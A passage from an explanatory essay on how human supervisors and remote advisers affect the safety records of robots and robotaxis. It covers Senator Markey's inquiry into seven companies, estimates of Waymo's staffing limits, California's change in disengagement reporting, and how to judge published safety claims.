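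The cleanest comparison runs the same moment with and without the intervention, which is possible in a simulator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to request help while exploring tunnels and similar places. To test whether the help made a difference, they picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each one with and without a human intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it continued alone (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0).

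The people in this comparison were simulated too, using a model based on 27 real operators, and they answered every request immediately. The study measured the area explored, not accidents. A robot that gets further may meet more hazards, so we can't tell from the result whether the help made it safer.

With real robots, the team has to look for similar moments in its records, and the supervisor's choices get in the way. In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık model when people intervene. They assume that a person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so compares what they would do themselves with what they expect from the robot:

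**chance of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)**

Here *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the person's own action is worth 2 points and *c* is 1. They intervene 16% of the time if they expect the robot's action to be worth 2 points as well, 50% of the time if they expect it to be worth 1 point, and 98% of the time if they expect it to be worth −1 point.

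Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a hole. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier ones. However, it accounts only for the present moment, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do.

If people choose in roughly this way, the moments they leave alone are safer than the ones they interrupt. In the running example, the trials without an intervention had a collision rate of 0.33%. Applying that rate to the 80 interventions would suggest that the supervisor prevented less than one collision, but in the simulation the number is about 56.

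Matching on distance and speed would help only if the log contains whatever the supervisor reacted to. The supervisor may have heard a wheel slipping or known that the box was full of glass. If the supervisor always steps in when the robot is moving fast and close to a box, the log has no similar moments without an intervention to compare against.

A model of the supervisor could correct for this. If the supervisor stops 95% of dangerous trials, each collision that gets through stands for 20 dangerous trials, and the three collisions imply 60, or 6%. But the answer is very sensitive to the supervisor's catch rate:

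| Share of dangerous trials the supervisor stops | Implied dangerous trials | Unassisted accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 3% |
| 95% | 60 | 6% |
| 97% | 100 | 10% |

There were also only three collisions, so even if the team knew the share was exactly 95%, chance alone would leave a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 17.5%.

Help-withheld trials with a disconnected joystick offer better matches, since the supervisor's attempts to intervene don't change how the trial ends.

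### Asking reviewers

Reviewers don't need a simulator, and they can notice things missing from the log, such as a visitor looking at a phone. But they have to imagine what the robot would have done and how the visitor would have reacted. People can disagree even about trials they have watched to the end, as the three researchers did about the robot that tipped its cup over.

A reviewer who knows that someone intervened may assume there was a good reason. The team should therefore cut each video just before the takeover, so that the supervisor's movements don't reveal it, and mix in clips cut at similar points from trials that ran to the end without help. The reviewer judges all the clips in the same way, and the team can measure the reviewer's errors on the clips from unassisted trials, because it knows how those trials ended.

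Suppose that a reviewer predicts a collision in 90% of the clips that really led to one and in 40% of those that didn't. The same reviewer predicts a collision for 51 of the 68 interventions, or 75%. The team can correct this figure:

**true share = (share predicted − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

This gives (75% − 40%) / (90% − 40%) = 70%, or 56 of the 80 interventions, close to the simulation's result. The same formula can correct a simulator that misses some collisions and predicts others that would not have happened. The correction works only if the clips with known endings are about as hard to judge as the interventions. If the known collisions were all obvious, the reviewer's detection rate on the interventions would be lower than 90%, and the corrected share would be too low.

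Reviewers and supervisors may also share a mistaken idea of the robot, for example by underestimating how late it can brake. A simulator that runs the actual policy doesn't have this bias, though it has other errors. If the simulator's result differs from the reviewer's judgment about an intervention, the team can put a foam box where the obstacle was, start the real robot from the logged position and speed, and let it continue.

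## Judging a published safety claim from outside

Simulations, matched comparisons and reviews all need recordings that only the team has. Someone who reads a safety claim in a press release doesn't have these recordings, but can still learn a lot by asking five questions in order.

| Question | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|
| Who could intervene? | One supervisor |
| By what means? | Taking over, which ended the trial |
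| How often did they? | In 80 of 1,000 trials, 50 of them in the log |
| How did the team score those trials? | As safe, if it publishes a rate of 0.3% |
| Who else checked? | A reviewer, who found 18 interventions missing from the log |

Suppose the team publishes only its 3 collisions in 1,000 trials. A reader who knows that a supervisor was present, but not how often they stepped in, can only place the unassisted accident rate between 0.3% and 100%, because the supervisor might have rescued the robot in all 997 other trials. Adding the 50 logged interventions lowers the top of the range to 5.3%. That limit is slightly too low, but it is far more informative than having no count.

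### Who can help a robotaxi, and how

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about the people who remotely help their driverless vehicles. His office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and the companies' letters in a single file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). None of the seven companies said how often its vehicles need help.

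| Company | What remote staff can do | Reason for giving no frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Figures aren't comparable and are confidential |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest a path | None stated |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
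| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Give information or advice | Trade secrets, and the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None stated |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows direct remote control. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only as a last resort and when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, for example to move a car that has stopped in a bad place. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

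Markey's questions covered only remote staff, but someone in the vehicle can also prevent an accident. His office notes that Motional's vehicles typically still had a person on board. A reader should therefore ask about both remote staff and people in the vehicle.

The way help is given also limits which accidents it can prevent. According to Waymo's letter, advisers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres a second, so an adviser can't stop it from hitting a child who runs into the road. The adviser can affect slower decisions, such as whether to enter a closed street or pass a stopped vehicle.

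Advice can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but his report cites a case where federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case doesn't show how often this happens. But a vehicle often asks for advice because it is unsure, and it may then judge the answer poorly.

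### Why the companies keep the number private

Waymo argues that disclosing how often its cars request human help would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds*. Neither explanation for withholding the numbers can be tested without them. There is a precedent for disclosing similar data, since companies testing in California reported their safety drivers' takeovers for years and the state published the reports.

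Another reason is that the figures could mislead. May Mobility points out that companies define and count remote assistance differently. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a path around an obstacle, and its software resolves the "vast majority" of them before a person answers, so a raw count would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people.

This is a good argument against publishing only a raw count. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, a figure that would exclude the cleanliness checks and unanswered requests. The companies didn't provide that either.

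Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual static obstacles, and that by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. It credits better software. Without totals, readers can't tell from these shares how much the need for help fell. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions at first, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, a 6% share would mean only about 6 interactions about obstacles. If the total instead grew to 15,000, a 6% share would still mean 900 interactions about obstacles.

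The companies also say that advice isn't driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's remote staff to air traffic controllers, who don't steer the planes. But Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who supplies even one input can count as a driver. He says a Waymo car waiting for help arguably drops for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, where the car needs no human driver in the conditions it was built for, to Level 2, where a human must supervise.

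Whether an adviser is legally a driver matters for licensing and liability, but less for judging a safety record, because advice can change the outcome as much as steering can. If the supervisor in trial 412 had messaged the robot to stop instead of using the joystick, the robot would still have needed a person's help to avoid the box.

### What 70 people can do

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines.

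These figures set an upper limit on how often people can help:

**interactions per hour ≤ people on duty × 3,600 / seconds per interaction**

Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds". If each one takes 30 seconds, one person can handle at most 120 an hour, and 70 people can handle at most 8,400. Across 3,000 vehicles, that is a limit of 2.8 interactions per vehicle-hour. At four million miles a week, the fleet covers about 23,800 miles every hour, so the limit is about 0.35 interactions per mile.

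| Length of an interaction | Most per hour | Most per vehicle-hour | Most per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | 8.4 | 1.06 |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

This is only an upper limit on the number of interactions. To reach it, all 70 people would have to work without a pause, and some of them handle collisions, the police and tow trucks instead of routine requests. The true number could be a hundred times lower.

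The figure per vehicle-hour also assumes that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at all times. If only half were, the limit for each vehicle on the road would be 5.6. The figure per mile avoids this problem because it uses the distance the fleet covered. Both limits apply to requests that a person handles, and the cars may send many more that the software resolves first.

The calculation rules out constant remote driving. If each person drives one car, 70 people can control at most 2.3% of 3,000 vehicles at once. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) also concludes from the ratio that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input, but the ratio doesn't establish that. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. The staffing figure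 is therefore consistent with a fleet that needs help on every ride or on only one ride in a thousand.

The staffing figure also can't show how many accidents the advice prevents. At the 30-second ceiling, there would be about 350,000 interactions per million miles. If only one in 100,000 of them prevented an injury crash, people would be preventing 3.5 such crashes per million miles, about five times the 0.67 that Waymo reports. This estimate is probably far too high, since the real number of interactions is likely well below the ceiling and advice comes too slowly to prevent most collisions. But ruling it out requires knowing how often the interactions happen and having some evidence of what the advice changed.

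An hourly average also hides surges. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights had failed. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Stanford CIS, the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that they could go, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses. Staff therefore had the least time for each car when the cars needed the most help. Zoox plans for such surges by putting fewer robotaxis on the road when its remote staff are too busy.

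### What the crash record covers, and who checks it

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars were ten times less likely than human drivers in the same cities to be in a collision involving a serious injury. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports that he based this on over 100 million miles.

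A crash record like this counts a ride with remote advice as safe unless it ends in a crash. This is right for a claim about the cars and their advisers together, which is what passengers and other road users experience. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made the related argument at the hearing that the companies are the drivers, and that a vehicle is only as safe as the company responsible for it.

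The record doesn't show how the cars would perform without remote advice, or with 70 people advising 30,000 vehicles. Waymo's simulations of takeovers, published in 2020, estimated what would have happened without the person in the driver's seat, not without a remote adviser.

The wording of a claim can also affect which incidents are counted. Nuro told Markey that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles with no "at-fault" incidents. This excludes incidents that were someone else's fault, and Nuro didn't explain in its letter who decided fault. Even if the count is right, by the rule of three the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.8 at-fault incidents per million miles.

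Waymo can point to an outside audit on the last question. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites, examined the training and checked whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence about who can intervene and how, but Waymo's account of it doesn't include a count of interventions.

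An outside checker also needs the full recording. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the incident before the dragging began.

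### Humanoids

The public record is much smaller for humanoid robots than for robotaxis. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled them remotely at least part of the time. One of the robots told a guest that a human was assisting it. This answers the first two questions, but it doesn't show which movements or sentences came from a person, so the event provides almost no evidence about what Optimus could do alone.

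The Optimus robot that fell in Miami in December 2025 is a harder case because the video can't show whether anyone was controlling it. Tesla could settle this by publishing the operator console's records for that minute, but that would only explain this one fall.

1X is more open about the remote operators of its NEO home robot, so a buyer knows who can intervene and how. The buyer still needs to know how often they intervene, ideally for each chore. If NEO loads the dishwasher without breaking a plate, this shows that the robot and its operator can do the chore together. To support a claim that NEO is careful by itself, 1X would have to report the chores NEO did with no operator connected, including the ones that went wrong.

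The kind of source also matters. Some accounts of hidden robot operators cite an "MIT report" from February 2026, but it was an article in *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine the university owns. A magazine article can be good evidence that hidden operators exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### Why share of distance is a poor measure

A delivery robot in Seoul reportedly covers 99.2% of its route by itself. This figure gives the share of the distance covered without help, but not how often people intervened or where.

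If a robot drives itself for 99.2% of a 10-kilometre route, a person steers it for the other 80 metres. That is enough to cross ten streets that are each 8 metres wide. The robot could therefore have driven itself along every pavement and needed a person at every road crossing, or it could have needed a person only once, for 80 metres, because of building work.

| What people do on a 10-kilometre route | Interventions | Share of distance alone |
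|---|---|---|
| Steer around one building site, 80 metres long | 1 | 99.2% |
| Steer across ten roads, 8 metres each | 10 | 99.2% |
| Stop the robot before each of ten roads, then let it continue | 10 | 100% |
| Tell the robot when to cross each of ten roads | 10 | 100% |

The last two rows score 100% because a stop or a message doesn't move the robot any distance. In trial 412, the supervisor prevented a collision without moving the robot.

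Road crossings are where a delivery robot is most likely to meet a car. If all the serious hazards are at crossings and a person handles every one, the robot's accident record contains no evidence about how it would cross a road alone. A more useful report would give the number of interventions per crossing and per kilometre of pavement, with the reason for each intervention. Results from crossings the robot made without help would be better still.

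### What California's disengagement reports measured

For years, the best-known public data on human help came from California's disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says a vehicle "disengages" when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits had to report these events and their miles driven every year. The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 cover more than 9 million miles.

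Readers often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, but this figure, like any intervention rate, depends on the driver as well as the software. A company with nervous safety drivers or difficult streets would look worse than one that tested on empty roads.

The reports also left out a lot of driving because they didn't cover commercial service under a deployment permit. As a result, they had the least information about the vehicles that the public was using. They didn't count remote advice either if the vehicle stayed in autonomous mode.

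California's DMV dropped the reports in rules it finalised on April 28, 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters on the draft had supported replacing them with reports of system failures, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

Companies now have to report:

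- the miles their vehicles travel
- every time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely
- every time a test driver takes over because of a system failure
- hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more

The new rules cover more vehicles because companies must also report stuck vehicles in commercial service. These reports include how long the vehicle was stopped and what the company tried before someone drove it away. But some information about how much people help is no longer available.

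| Event | Disengagement reports | Rules since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over after a sensor fails | Reported | Reported |
| Test driver takes over as a precaution | Reported | Not reported |
| Commercial robotaxi blocks a lane until someone drives it away | Not reported | Reported |
| Robotaxi stops, gets remote advice and drives on | Not reported | Not reported |

The second row matters most for the policy's own safety. A system failure means a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. If the robot in the running example were a test car, all 80 of its takeovers would have counted as disengagements under the old rules. Under the new rules, the company might not have to report any of them, because nothing was broken when the policy drove towards the box. This depends on how the DMV and the companies interpret "malfunction". The old figure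 was a poor measure of safety, but it at least gave readers a rough count of takeovers.

### New and proposed disclosure laws

California has since passed another law on autonomous vehicles, SB 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to send the DMV quarterly records on stuck vehicles, crashes and how quickly technicians reach them, among other things. The DMV must publish summary figures for each company. The law doesn't require companies to report how often remote staff give advice.

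The law also treats advising and driving differently. A remote driver, who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. A remote assistant, who gives information or advice, doesn't have to meet either condition, so Waymo can keep its advisers in the Philippines. However, companies will need enough staff to respond immediately to support requests from vehicles, and will have to work out the largest number of remote sessions they may need to run at once. A regulator that asked for this number would learn more about how much the vehicles depend on people than the public can learn from Waymo's figure of 70.

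In January 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a federal bill, the AV Safety Data Act, that would make companies report miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries. wtfvote.us' *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. The bill would help readers calculate accident rates, but its main provisions don't require companies to report how often vehicles receive remote advice.

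When he published the companies' letters on March 31, 2026, Markey asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate. He also promised a separate bill on remote operators that would set standards for their location, qualifications and communication delays, and include "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He doesn't appear to have introduced it yet.
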